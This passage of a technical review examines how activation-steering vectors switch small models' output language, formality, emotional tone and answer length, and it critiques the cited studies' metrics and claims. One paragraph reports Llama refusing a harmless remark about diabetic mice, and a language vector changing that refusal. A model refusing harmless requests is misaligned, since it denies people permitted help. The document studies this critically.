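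None of this explains why early layers did worse for Michaelov and colleagues, who tried strengths of up to eight times the natural gap. A more likely reason is which tokens they edited. They describe steering as changing the last token's state, so the rest of the prompt still shows the original language, as in Qian and Scherrer's early patches. Editing every token at an early layer might work by making the prompt look as if it were in the target language, and an instruction-tuned model would then tend to answer in that language. A late edit acts more directly on the choice of the next word.

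The evidence therefore favours injecting a single-token plan vector at a layer from the middle onwards, except the last, where steering tended to cause repetition in both of Srivastav's models. The best layer for other aspects of output form has to be found separately. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, vectors for shorter answers generally worked best about 45 percent of the way through the network, much deeper than the best layer for language.

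### A search procedure

Raj's method can be adapted to language and register. Raj first tried every layer with a strength of 1 in both directions, then tested more strengths at the nine layers around the best one. With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. Raj ran the final test on new questions and did not choose new settings after a failure.

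This order has a weakness for output language. The layer with the largest shift may also be the one that damages the text most, so fluency and meaning should count from the start. A version for a plan vector could run as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into one set for choosing the settings and one for the final test, and keep all translations of a question in the same set. The texts for making the vector should be separate from both.
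2. At each layer, measure the typical length of the hidden state and the gap between the average source and target states.
3. Edit each layer in turn, at the token where the vector will finally go, with steps of one and two full gaps. Score each setting by the share of outputs that are in the right form, fluent and still on topic.
4. At the five most promising neighbouring layers, add steps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 gaps. If the outputs barely change at any layer, try much larger steps, since a single token may need them.
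5. Among settings that score about equally well, take the smallest edit. Report it relative to the hidden state.
6. Fix the layer, token and strength, and run the final test once, alongside an unsteered run and a request in the prompt.

In a 24-layer model, steps 3 and 4 require testing 63 settings instead of the 120 in a full grid. With 70 prompts per setting, this produces 4,410 answers. If a single setting works less well for some target languages, the search should cover each language separately.

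Raj's final tests show why the separate prompts are useful, although the seven behaviours did not include language. The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on new questions (0.124, compared with 0.125), but general ability was less predictable. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did, and with 5 points, 43 of 56.

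Some of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to noise. With 1,500 questions, an edit that improved 2 percent of the answers and worsened another 2 percent would have a confidence interval reaching down to about −1 point. But the edits did real damage on tests outside the search. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 points on average, and the models' error in predicting ordinary text closely tracked the relative size of the edit. All the choices so far had relied on multiple-choice questions. When Raj let the models write freely, 12 of 288 comparisons contained an answer that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

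## How well small models switch language, and what it costs

Srivastav's experiments on Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct leave little doubt that steering can switch the output language of models with only 1 or 2 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence that answers keep their content when the language changes. Work on other models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gives a better idea of how much switching language harms the output.

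### How Srivastav ran the tests

Srivastav used 500 English–Chinese sentence pairs and 100 English–Spanish pairs from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. In the published samples, each prompt is a sentence from a news report, with no question or instruction. The experiments used four prompt templates and applied the vector in three ways: only while the model reads the prompt, only while it writes, or both. Steering only the prompt is closest to using a plan vector, but the published results don't separate the three.

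The 1.26 million outputs come from repeating the same sentences at many layers and steering strengths, so the experiment covers far more settings than topics. If both models received every sentence in both languages, there were 1,200 prompts, and each model wrote about 525 outputs per prompt.

As described earlier, the language axis at each layer is the principal component d that best separates the two languages. A hidden state h has the position

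z = (h − μ)·d

on this axis, where μ is the average state over both languages. With Δ as the average distance from the source language to the target along d, the two main interventions are

- steering: h′ = h + αΔd
- ablation: h′ = h − zd

Suppose English states average −5 on the axis and Chinese states average 5, so Δ is 10 for a switch to Chinese. Steering with α = 1 then moves an average English state to 5. Ablation moves every state to 0, halfway between the two averages.

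### Switching between English and Chinese

Srivastav lists four settings for Qwen as representative of high quality. Without steering, the share of Chinese characters was 0.000 for English prompts and 0.890 for Chinese ones.

| Switch | Layer | α | Chinese characters | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17 | 3 | 0.949 | 0.043 |
| English to Chinese | 24 | 0.5 | 0.981 | 0.036 |
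| Chinese to English | 18 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.124 |
| Chinese to English | 20 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.126 |

The random controls described earlier show that the direction of the edit caused the switch in Qwen. The evidence is weaker for Llama's late layers, where random vectors also had some effect.

Switching Qwen's output to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 of 24, where effective edits changed the hidden state by roughly 10 to 40 percent of its norm. Steering worked poorly at early layers and was also notably weak at layer 12. With α = 3 at layer 12, for example, the model still replied in English to a sentence about a diabetes researcher.

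Srivastav suggests that Qwen moves from language-neutral concepts to language-specific structures at layer 12 and that an edit there disrupts both. The Spanish results partly fit this. English-to-Spanish steering worked in Qwen at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 but not in between. But Spanish-to-English steering worked best at layers 12 to 17, and Llama had no comparable gap when switching to Chinese. A simpler explanation is that the difference between the languages is spread over several directions at layer 12, and the method covers only a small part of it because it uses one direction per layer. Adding the full difference in means at that layer would test this.

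Srivastav reports no weak point at layer 12 for switches from Chinese to English. However, one sample from that layer starts in Chinese, gives Bob Dylan's name in Latin letters and then continues in English.

### Repetition at the last layer

Steering at the last layer often led to repetitive loops in both models, and the mathematics suggests why. If the edit comes after everything the last layer has computed, only the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix U remain. The scores for the next token are then

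U · norm(h + αΔd)

As α grows, h makes up less of the sum, and the scores approach U · norm(Δd). This limit doesn't depend on the context, so the model keeps producing the same few tokens. After an edit at an earlier layer, later layers can still bring the context back in.

By the same reasoning, a weak edit at the last layer can work. Layer 24 with α = 0.5, near the bottom of a range that went up to 30, had the lowest repetition of the four listed settings. Its sample is fluent Chinese that keeps the researcher's name and position. Srivastav's summary that the final layers consistently collapse into repetition is therefore too broad, because the risk depends on the strength.

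### Switching between English and Spanish

The Spanish tests check that the axis controls more than script. Srivastav scored them by the probability a language classifier gave to Spanish. In Qwen, that probability reached 1.000 at layer 17 with α = 3, and it fell to 0.000 at several settings when steering in the other direction. In Llama, English-to-Spanish steering worked at layers 4 to 10 and 14 to 16.

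These scores can hide small failures. Two replies to a Spanish prompt, steered at layers 12 and 14 of Qwen, begin "La statement you provided contains a" and continue in English. The classifier would almost certainly label both as English, although the first word is Spanish.

As in the earlier text that begins with "Le", one word in the original language did not keep the rest of these replies in that language. If the vector was still acting while the model wrote, its effect was evidently stronger than that of a single word. The text might not have switched language so easily if the vector had been applied only at the prompt.

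### Does the model fall back to English?

Srivastav also removed the axis from Qwen's hidden states while the model answered Chinese prompts. Removing it at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters at 0.890, but removing it at layer 24 lowered the share to 0.176. In Llama, removing it at the last of the 16 layers lowered the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that both models default to English once the signal for another language is gone.

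The ablation results alone don't establish that English is the model's default. Ablation puts a hidden state halfway between Chinese and English rather than leaving it without a language. Because the axis runs between these two languages, any move away from Chinese is a move towards English. A better test would ablate an axis between Chinese and Spanish. If the model then answered Chinese prompts in English, that would be much stronger evidence for a default.

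The steering result at the same layer raises another problem for the idea that the model defaults to English at the midpoint. Setting α to 0.5 moves an average English state halfway to Chinese. In the example above, it goes from −5 to 0, the same point where ablation puts a Chinese state. If the model defaulted to English there, the output should have been English in both cases, but steering produced 98.1 percent Chinese characters, while ablation left only 17.6 percent.

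Both results are possible if the averages, which Srivastav computed from United Nations documents, don't match the states in a chat answer. Suppose English states average −2 in a chat and the output becomes Chinese above 1. Steering by half of Δ would move the English states to 3, which gives Chinese, while ablation would move Chinese states to 0, which gives English. The apparent default would then depend on where the zero point lies on the axis.

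A drop in Chinese characters doesn't prove that the text replacing them is good English, and the published samples all come from steering runs. Ablating one axis didn't completely remove the original language, particularly in the Spanish tests. Srivastav takes this as a sign that the model encodes language redundantly, in several directions.

There is better evidence that models switch to English more easily than to other languages. Qian and Scherrer found this with patching, and Michaelov and colleagues found it with LiSeCo in their eight-model comparison. In Llama, however, fewer settings worked well from Spanish to English than from English to Spanish, which is an exception to Srivastav's claim that both models switch to English more easily.

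### Replies with changed content

Most of the steered samples are replies to the prompt, and some change the facts, although Srivastav describes them as fluent translations that keep the meaning. One prompt was a report in Chinese that the Swedish Academy had given up trying to reach Bob Dylan about the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without steering, the model replied in Chinese, disputing part of the report but correctly confirming that Dylan won the prize. When steered into English at layer 18, it replied that Dylan had never received the prize.

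The steering vector may not cause these errors. Small models make similar ones without steering, and Qwen's unsteered English reply to the sentence about the diabetes researcher contains a false correction of the researcher's job. A model's knowledge may also differ between languages. The steered English reply should therefore be compared with an unsteered reply to the English version of the prompt. If both replies deny the prize, the error comes from the model's English knowledge and not from steering.

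The choice of layer also affects the content of the reply. At layer 18 of Qwen, one English sentence produced a Spanish reply that repeated the researcher's name and position. At layer 19, with the same strength, the reply contained a hope that the information was useful and a question about what the user wanted to know. Srivastav's automatic measures cover language, repetition and variety of tokens but not meaning, so the only evidence that meaning survives is a handful of samples. Most of these break off after a few dozen words, so they also don't show whether a longer answer would stay in the new language.

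Srivastav further argues that language and safety behaviour are independent, because a Spanish refusal became an English one. The prompt, which Srivastav calls harmful, is a harmless remark that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. Llama's unsteered response was a refusal in Spanish. Steering at layer 5 produced an English refusal, but it was about child abuse rather than mice. The other two steered outputs, both from layer 9, dropped the refusal and asked for more context, in a mixture of Spanish and English at α = 1 and in English at α = 2.

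Dropping the refusal was an improvement for this prompt, but it is evidence against independence because a language vector changed whether the model refused. A proper test would compare refusal rates before and after steering on many harmful and harmless prompts. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt independence, because it found that language and behaviour vectors that worked separately often interfered with each other when added together.

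### Translation and question answering

Any loss in performance from steering is easier to measure on tasks with correct answers. In an EACL workshop paper, *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered three base models with one SAE feature at a time. The Llama-3.1-8B results mentioned earlier come from the same experiments. The prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence but did not name the target language, so the feature had to supply it. In the comparison runs, the prompt named the language. The table averages the results for German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, with 100 sentences per language.

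| Model | Right language, steered | BLEU, steered | Right language, named in prompt | BLEU, named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 9.1 | 98% | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 11.7 | 97% | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 14.8 | 95% | 30.7 |

The smallest model switched language as reliably as the others but had the lowest translation scores. Steering language-specific neurons did worse still, producing the right language in 5 percent of Gemma 2 2B's outputs, 25 percent of Gemma 2 9B's and 45 percent of Llama's.

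Zwirner and colleagues attribute the low BLEU scores to extra text. The steered models usually translated the sentence and then kept writing, sometimes adding a new English sentence and sometimes long strings of "2.2.2.2". This could account for much of the loss. BLEU combines the shares of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also appear in the reference. If a correct translation makes up only half of the output, each share and therefore the score is roughly halved, which is about how much Llama's German score fell.

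Some of the translations are also worse. One German sample begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which copies the English word order and uses the wrong preposition. A Chinese sample about a plane crash leaves out the verb for "crashed". Scoring only the text before the first line break would separate bad translations from good ones that are followed by extra text.

Raising the steering strength by 50 percent clearly increased the share of outputs in the right language and slightly improved BLEU, while halving it sharply lowered both.

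Zwirner and colleagues then gave Llama a passage and a question in English and tried to get an answer in another language by using the feature, asking in the prompt, or doing both. GPT-4 judged 100 answers per language.

| Language | Method | Right language | Correct among these | Correct and in right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Feature | 38% | 71% | 27% |
| German | Request | 36% | 75% | 27% |
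| German | Both | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish | Feature | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Spanish | Request | 29% | 62% | 18% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese | Feature | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| Chinese | Request | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 57% | 55% |

Combining steering with the request worked best in every language. The request alone was a weak baseline because a base model may not follow it, and an instruction-tuned Llama might have needed less steering.

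The results show no large drop in accuracy, but they can't rule out a moderate one. For Chinese, the request alone produced only 20 answers in Chinese, 13 of them correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. The three methods also succeeded on different questions, and the published results don't include the accuracy of ordinary English answers. Choosing the best of three features on the same questions probably raised the steered scores a little.

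### When more answers count but fewer are right

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* provides a larger comparison. Its method computes a vector for each language by subtracting the average state over all languages from that language's average state. To switch languages, it adds the target's vector and subtracts the source's. The overall average cancels, leaving the difference between the two languages' means. The method scales this difference to a fixed length and applies it at every layer.

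When the question and the answer are in the same language, steering only has to reinforce the language the model would normally use. An earlier method, LSI, edits only the coordinates that a probe has identified as language-specific. It lowered accuracy on the MultiQ question set by 11.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.7 in Gemma 2 2B. With *ReCoVeR*, accuracy fell by 3.1 points in Llama, rose by 0.9 in Qwen and hardly changed in Gemma.

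Llama's accuracy on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.4 points in all five languages tested. This is a mild test because the model only had to pick an option and wrote almost no text.

Answering in a language other than the prompt's is harder. The next table covers such requests on MultiQ with non-English prompts. The language figures are shares of lines, and an answer counts as correct only if it is also in the requested language.

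| Model | Right language, request only | Right language, with vector | Correct, request only | Correct, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 93.7% | 16.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0% | 88.1% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 76.1% | 17.9% | 27.4% |

Steering increased the number of usable answers in every model, but a rough comparison is less favourable. With the vector, the share of correct answers divided by the share of lines in the right language fell from about 50 percent in each model to 27 percent in Llama and 36 percent in the other two.

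Steering may not have made any particular answer worse. Without the vector, the models may have answered in the requested language mainly when the questions were easy or in languages they handled well, while with it they also did so on harder questions. Comparing only the questions that a model answered in the right language both with and without the vector would separate this effect from any real decline in answer quality.

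Gurgurov and colleagues measured general ability more directly, with four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One vector, fixed strength | 62.3% |
| One vector, strength set by a gate | 68.1% |
| Two vectors, fixed strengths | 41.6% |
| Two vectors, gates trained together | 63.9% |

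A gate is a small trained function, α = w·h + b, that sets the steering strength based on the current hidden state. Like the state-dependent steps described earlier, it can apply almost no steering to a token when the text already has the wanted property. The experiments also covered behaviours such as humour and refusal, so the averages don't isolate the damage from language vectors. But they show that two fixed vectors can do much more than twice the damage of one.

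### Reducing unwanted code-switching

Code-switching means changing language within a text. People often do it on purpose, but a model that does it unasked may produce an answer that the user can't read. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, tried to reduce it by changing the language component in the final layers:

h′ = h − s(h·v)v

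Here v is the first principal component of the hidden states of parallel sentences, and s is the strength. With s = 1, the edit removes the component completely.

They fitted v on 200 parallel sentences and tested it on 1,000 excerpts from English talks, translating the second half of each excerpt into another language. They then compared the model's predictions for the next token after the all-English text (P) with its predictions after the mixed text (Q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

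KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. The results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Second language | Before steering | After steering | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8.94 | 5.19 | −2.9 |
| Russian | 7.78 | 5.43 | −2.2 |
| Spanish | 6.37 | 5.86 | −1.4 |
| Hindi | 8.73 | 8.73 | 0 |

Even the Chinese result is far from a full return to English. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 8.94 means the mixed text made the tokens expected in English about 7,600 times less likely on average, and a divergence of 5.19 means they were still about 180 times less likely.

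The best strengths don't remove the language component, although the method is described as doing so. In the formula, s = −2.9 multiplies the component by 3.9. If the code used the opposite sign, the same number would multiply it by −1.9, reversing it and making it larger. The method may have worked by pushing strongly towards English, which would be closer to ordinary steering than to ablation.

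The test measures how far an edit can override the language of the preceding text. It does not measure accidental switching, because a Chinese word is a sensible continuation after half a page of Chinese. Goncharov and colleagues did not have the model write whole answers, and they note that naturally occurring language mixtures may behave differently.

*ReCoVeR* tested real outputs with Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark. English prompts asked for an answer in one of 14 other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of lines in the right language rose from 81.8 to 94.5 percent with the vectors, and to 96.6 percent with a small trained addition. Llama 3.1 8B went from 91.0 to 97.9 percent with the vectors alone. When Gemma only had to answer in the language of the prompt, the untrained vectors did not help (88.4 percent without them, 87.8 with them), but the trained version reached 98.1 percent.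 For a model of this size, language steering is therefore better tested as a way to support an explicit request.

### Using language vectors to improve accuracy

A language vector might also help a model understand a question, even if the output language doesn't need to change. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. In-context learning means using such examples without changing the model's weights. Kirtane and Huang computed difference-in-means vectors from sets of six questions and answers in both languages and added them to the prompt's hidden states.

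The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on two sets of maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | MGSM | MSVAMP | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English examples | 61.0 | 65.8 | 61.4 |
| Examples in several languages | 63.2 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| English examples and vector | 65.9 | 68.6 | 64.3 |
| Examples in the question's language | 68.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 |

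The vector closed more than half of the gap between using English examples and using examples in the question's language. On MGSM, it also raised accuracy by 2.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.7 points in the 14-billion-parameter version.

It is less clear that knowledge of the language caused the gains. For each language and task, Kirtane and Huang searched 96 combinations of layer, strength and token position. When they tuned random vectors in the same way on XNLI, Llama's accuracy rose by 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the language vector. Qwen 7B gained 0.5 points with random vectors and 0.7 with the language vector, while Qwen 14B gained 0.6 and 1.9. On MGSM, each language had only about 84 test questions, so one question changed its score by about 1.2 points.

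Vectors built from ordinary parallel sentences did much worse than vectors built from the task itself. In Llama, the parallel-sentence vectors raised the MGSM average by only 1 point and lowered XNLI by 2.5. If the vectors contained only language, their source should have mattered less, so those built from the task probably also carried information about its format.

One transfer between tasks failed badly. Steering with vectors made from MSVAMP lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy on XNLI from 75.2 to 48.0 percent. In Thai it was 29 percent, worse than guessing among the three options. The scoring accepted an answer only if its first word was exactly one of the three English labels, so some of this loss may come from answers in the wrong form. Kirtane and Huang also reused settings tuned for other vectors, so the steering strength may have been too high.

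Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, instead adjusted neurons specific to the input language and slightly weakened those shared between languages when the input was not English. They left the last two layers alone because these are sensitive to disturbance. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 5.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.2 to 1.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Results varied widely by language on XQuAD, where the model has to produce an answer from a passage. Llama's score in Spanish rose from 34.2 to 50.6, but Qwen's score in Hindi fell from 33.1 to 26.0 even though its average rose.

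### Diagnosing a failed switch

A low score for language steering can have different causes, some of which call for opposite remedies. If the output never switches, the edit may be too weak, or the vector may capture the language poorly, as perhaps with Georgian and Maltese in *CLaS-Bench*. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a separate region, or basin, in the space of hidden states for each language. A fixed step may also fall short of the target basin on some prompts, so the paper proposes a method that chooses a strength for each prompt. If the output is repetitive, the remedy is usually a weaker edit or an earlier layer.

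The table lists common symptoms, with checks that help tell the causes apart. Unsteered answers to the same questions in both languages help in every case.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | The edit is small relative to the hidden state; the layer resists, like layer 12 in Qwen; the vector captures the language poorly | Report the relative size of the edit; try larger steps and other layers; ask for the language in the prompt to see whether the model can write it |
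| Mixed language or script | The strength is barely sufficient; the first word escaped the edit; the text contains foreign names | Classify each line and read the first few words; compare the script ratio with ordinary answers; start the edit at the last prompt token |
| Repetition | The edit is too strong or too close to the last layer; a base model doesn't know where to stop | Halve the strength; move to an earlier layer; test a random vector of equal length; score the text before the first line break separately |
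| English fallback | The prompt and earlier text pull towards English; the effect of a single edit fades; an ablation has moved the state towards English | Generate longer answers and find where English begins; add a request to the prompt; repeat an ablation with an axis that doesn't involve English |
| Lost content | The edit is too strong; the vector carries the topic or format of its examples; the model knows less in the target language | Compare with an unsteered answer to the translated question; rebuild the vector from parallel sentences on varied topics; have a judge score relevance separately from language |

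## Steering register and style

A register vector is harder to build than a language vector, and its success is harder to judge, because register varies by degree and the right level depends on the reader. Register also overlaps with topic and mood, and each language marks it differently.

### A scale instead of a switch

Difference-in-means vectors for style usually come from examples at two extremes, such as formal and informal, with nothing in between. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for setting how closely a model follows an instruction, argues that increasing the strength of such a vector therefore doesn't reliably strengthen the style gradually, and may only make the text less fluent.

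The method gets its intermediate levels from the model's own predictions. Let p₀ be the next-token probabilities without an instruction such as "Be formal", and p₁ the probabilities with it. The target at level a is

p ∝ p₀^(1−a) · p₁^a

Suppose a letter can begin only with "Hey" or "Dear", which are equally likely without an instruction, and the instruction raises the probability of "Dear" to 80 percent. The target probability of "Dear" is 67 percent at steering level a = 0.5, 80 percent at a = 1, and 94 percent at a = 2. A small trained network edits the hidden states of the frozen model so that the model matches these targets. In tests, scores for concepts such as "Shakespeare" and personas such as "Be humorous" rose with the level. Training used levels only up to a = 2 because the targets become less coherent beyond that.

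### Register, content and grammar

Examples that differ only in register are also hard to find. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite texts by changing one aspect of their style and keeping the rest the same. GPT-4.1 then scored how much each of six aspects had changed. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5 percent of the rewrites meant to change vocabulary and 93.5 percent of those meant to change tone, but in only 63.5 percent for perspective and 25.5 percent for structure. A vector made from pairs of original and rewritten texts will contain the unintended changes too.

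Languages differ in where they mark politeness. *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of requests to virtual assistants in 51 languages, lists 21 with a familiar and a polite "you", like the French "tu" and "vous". Another eight have more than two levels, and in seven, polite speakers leave the pronoun out. *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts* (2021) describes polite verb endings in Hindi, and *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) points to Japanese and Korean honorifics, or titles and words of respect. English sentences contain no examples of these choices, so a formality vector made from them is built without any.

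Counting polite forms in the output may require some manual work. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) reports that there is no simple and reliable way to automatically distinguish a polite "you" from a plural "you" with the same form, and the researchers sorted their examples by hand.

Informality is also difficult for automatic judges to label. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge on 100 steered outputs. People agreed with 99 percent of its labels for sentiment, 97 percent for topic and 89 percent for formality, but with only 55 percent of its "informal" labels. They saw each label when asked whether they agreed, which may have raised all four figures.

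### An informal direction shared across languages

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) reports the broadest test of register steering. The study searched Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, for SAE features that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian alike.

Their examples contain 163 words that have both an ordinary and a slang meaning. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". Because the same word appears on both sides, a feature that merely detects the word is no use for telling them apart. For each of 131,072 features at layer 20, they computed

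gⱼ = P(feature j is active | slang) − P(feature j is active | literal)

at the position of the word. They ranked the features by this gap in each language, took the top 100 and kept those on all three lists. Ten features remained. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Most slang features were not shared, however. Another 30 appeared on two lists and 210 on only one.

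The steering vector is the average of the ten feature directions, scaled to length 1. The directions are only loosely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15. If each has length 1, the steering vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.49 with a typical feature direction, compared with 0.32 if the ten directions were all perpendicular.

Kialy and colleagues added this vector at every generated token while the model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". They tested six strengths, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal), in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlation between strength and rated formality. A correlation of −1 would mean that formality falls in a perfectly straight line as strength increases.

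| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 |
| Thai | No | −0.499 |
| German | No | −0.458 |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 |
| Georgian | No | −0.328 |

The vector worked about as well in the six new languages as in the three that supplied the features. In English and German, vectors made from ten random features left formality almost unchanged, with average correlations of 0.01 and −0.06. The real vector reached −0.79 and −0.74 in the same test, which used only the strengths −150, 0 and 150.

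The vector still controls formality only loosely. Squaring the correlations in the table shows that steering strength accounts for only 11 to 26 percent of the variation in the ratings. The rest comes from chance, errors by the judge and differences between the openings, some of which begin with "Yo" or "Bro". The vector was also better at making text informal than formal. Across the six new languages, average formality was 0.25 at the most informal setting but only 0.55 at the most formal one, about the middle of the scale.

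### How far the formality scores can be trusted

People checked the judge's ratings in only four of the nine languages, with one fluent speaker of each rating 30 completions. Their ratings correlated with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, at 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 items, the true correlation in Russian could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.64. Two people's ratings of the same items correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, so the judge agreed with a person somewhat less than a second person did. No speaker rated the Japanese, Thai, Hindi, Georgian or Amharic completions, so the evidence for transfer to those languages comes entirely from the judge.

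About 10 percent of the outputs switched out of the target language, mostly into English. The share that stayed in the target language was above 95 percent for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese and above 80 percent for the others. Switches were more common at informal settings. The correlations include the switched outputs, so part of the apparent drop in formality in a language such as Georgian may come from casual English. Recomputing the correlations without those outputs would settle this.

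Kialy and colleagues also show that the model can use local slang instead of translating English expressions. With strong informal steering, the Russian film review included "бомба", literally "bomb". But this is the most common slang word in the Russian examples they used to find the features. A slang word in Thai or Amharic would be better evidence, because they used no examples from those languages.

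A feature apparently doesn't need to be shared by all three languages to steer well. In another test, they steered each source language with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for the source language itself. The correlations at the same layer were −0.72 to −0.77, much stronger than those for the ten shared features. They conclude that the informal signal extends beyond the features common to all three languages.

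The vector seems to control something closer to slang and casual enthusiasm than to politeness in general. The researchers acknowledge that slang and literal uses of a word differ in mood and topic as well as register. Few of the sentence openings address anyone, so the experiment hardly tests the choice between "tu" and "vous". It also doesn't compare steering with a request such as "Write informally", which an instruction-tuned model of this size would probably follow.

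### Strength and text quality

Formality may need weaker steering than language does. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered both in Mistral 7B Instruct by adding vectors to the outputs of all its attention heads. Language steering still worked fairly well at high strengths if the strength declined during the answer, but even weak steering towards formal or informal text sharply raised the paper's perplexity measure.

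That measure may exaggerate the damage. It tests how low a probability the steered model assigns to an answer that the ordinary model wrote when given four examples of the wanted style. A steered model that would write an equally fluent informal answer in different words also scores badly.

Steering only the first generated token, which is close to using a plan vector, succeeded for formal text, but the model writes formally by default. It did poorly for informal text and almost always failed to set the language. In one case the steered model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". The first word did not commit the text to Italian, and a first word will usually constrain register even less than language.

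The best evidence on how readers perceive steered style concerns emotional tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) made difference-in-means vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments, contrasting each emotion with the others. They multiplied each vector by one of eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 and added it at every layer of a Llama-3-8B variant.

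The study had 190 raters, ten for each of 19 prompts. Each rater read 48 texts and rated the intensity of every emotion and the clarity of each text from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rated intensity of the target emotion, and the correlation between the average human ratings and an emotion classifier's scores across the eight steering strengths.

| Target emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
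|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Readers noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. But text quality began to fall at a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2, so the intensities at 0.35 come from text that steering had already damaged. The average correlation of 0.776 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation compares only eight pairs of averages, and any two measures that both rise with strength will correlate well.

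Text steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad to human readers, but the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. A formality classifier could similarly fail to detect that a vector for informal text also makes the text ruder or more cheerful.

Individual raters were not very consistent with each other. For the five emotions that worked, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect, while the average of ten raters reached 0.71 to 0.87. If formality is similar, one speaker per language, as in the cross-language study, is far too few. A smaller experiment in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to use human raters. Five of its authors compared pairs of steered texts and found smaller gaps between methods than GPT-4o did.

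Diallo and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a written request for the same emotion.

### Length

Length is easier to measure than register because one can count words. It also comes in degrees, and here a single vector does give some control over them. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made a conciseness vector from prompts with and without instructions such as "The answer should be brief". They tested it on Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, using 50 prompts that didn't mention length. Answers became shorter as the strength rose. For one request for a film plot, the results were:

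| Strength | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 15 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 |
| 10 | 203 | 10 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 |

The shorter stories also have different plots. The hero is an artist called Alex at strength 0, Leo at 5, Elara at 10 and Lila at 20. If a user asks a factual question, a change in content like this could matter more than the change in length.

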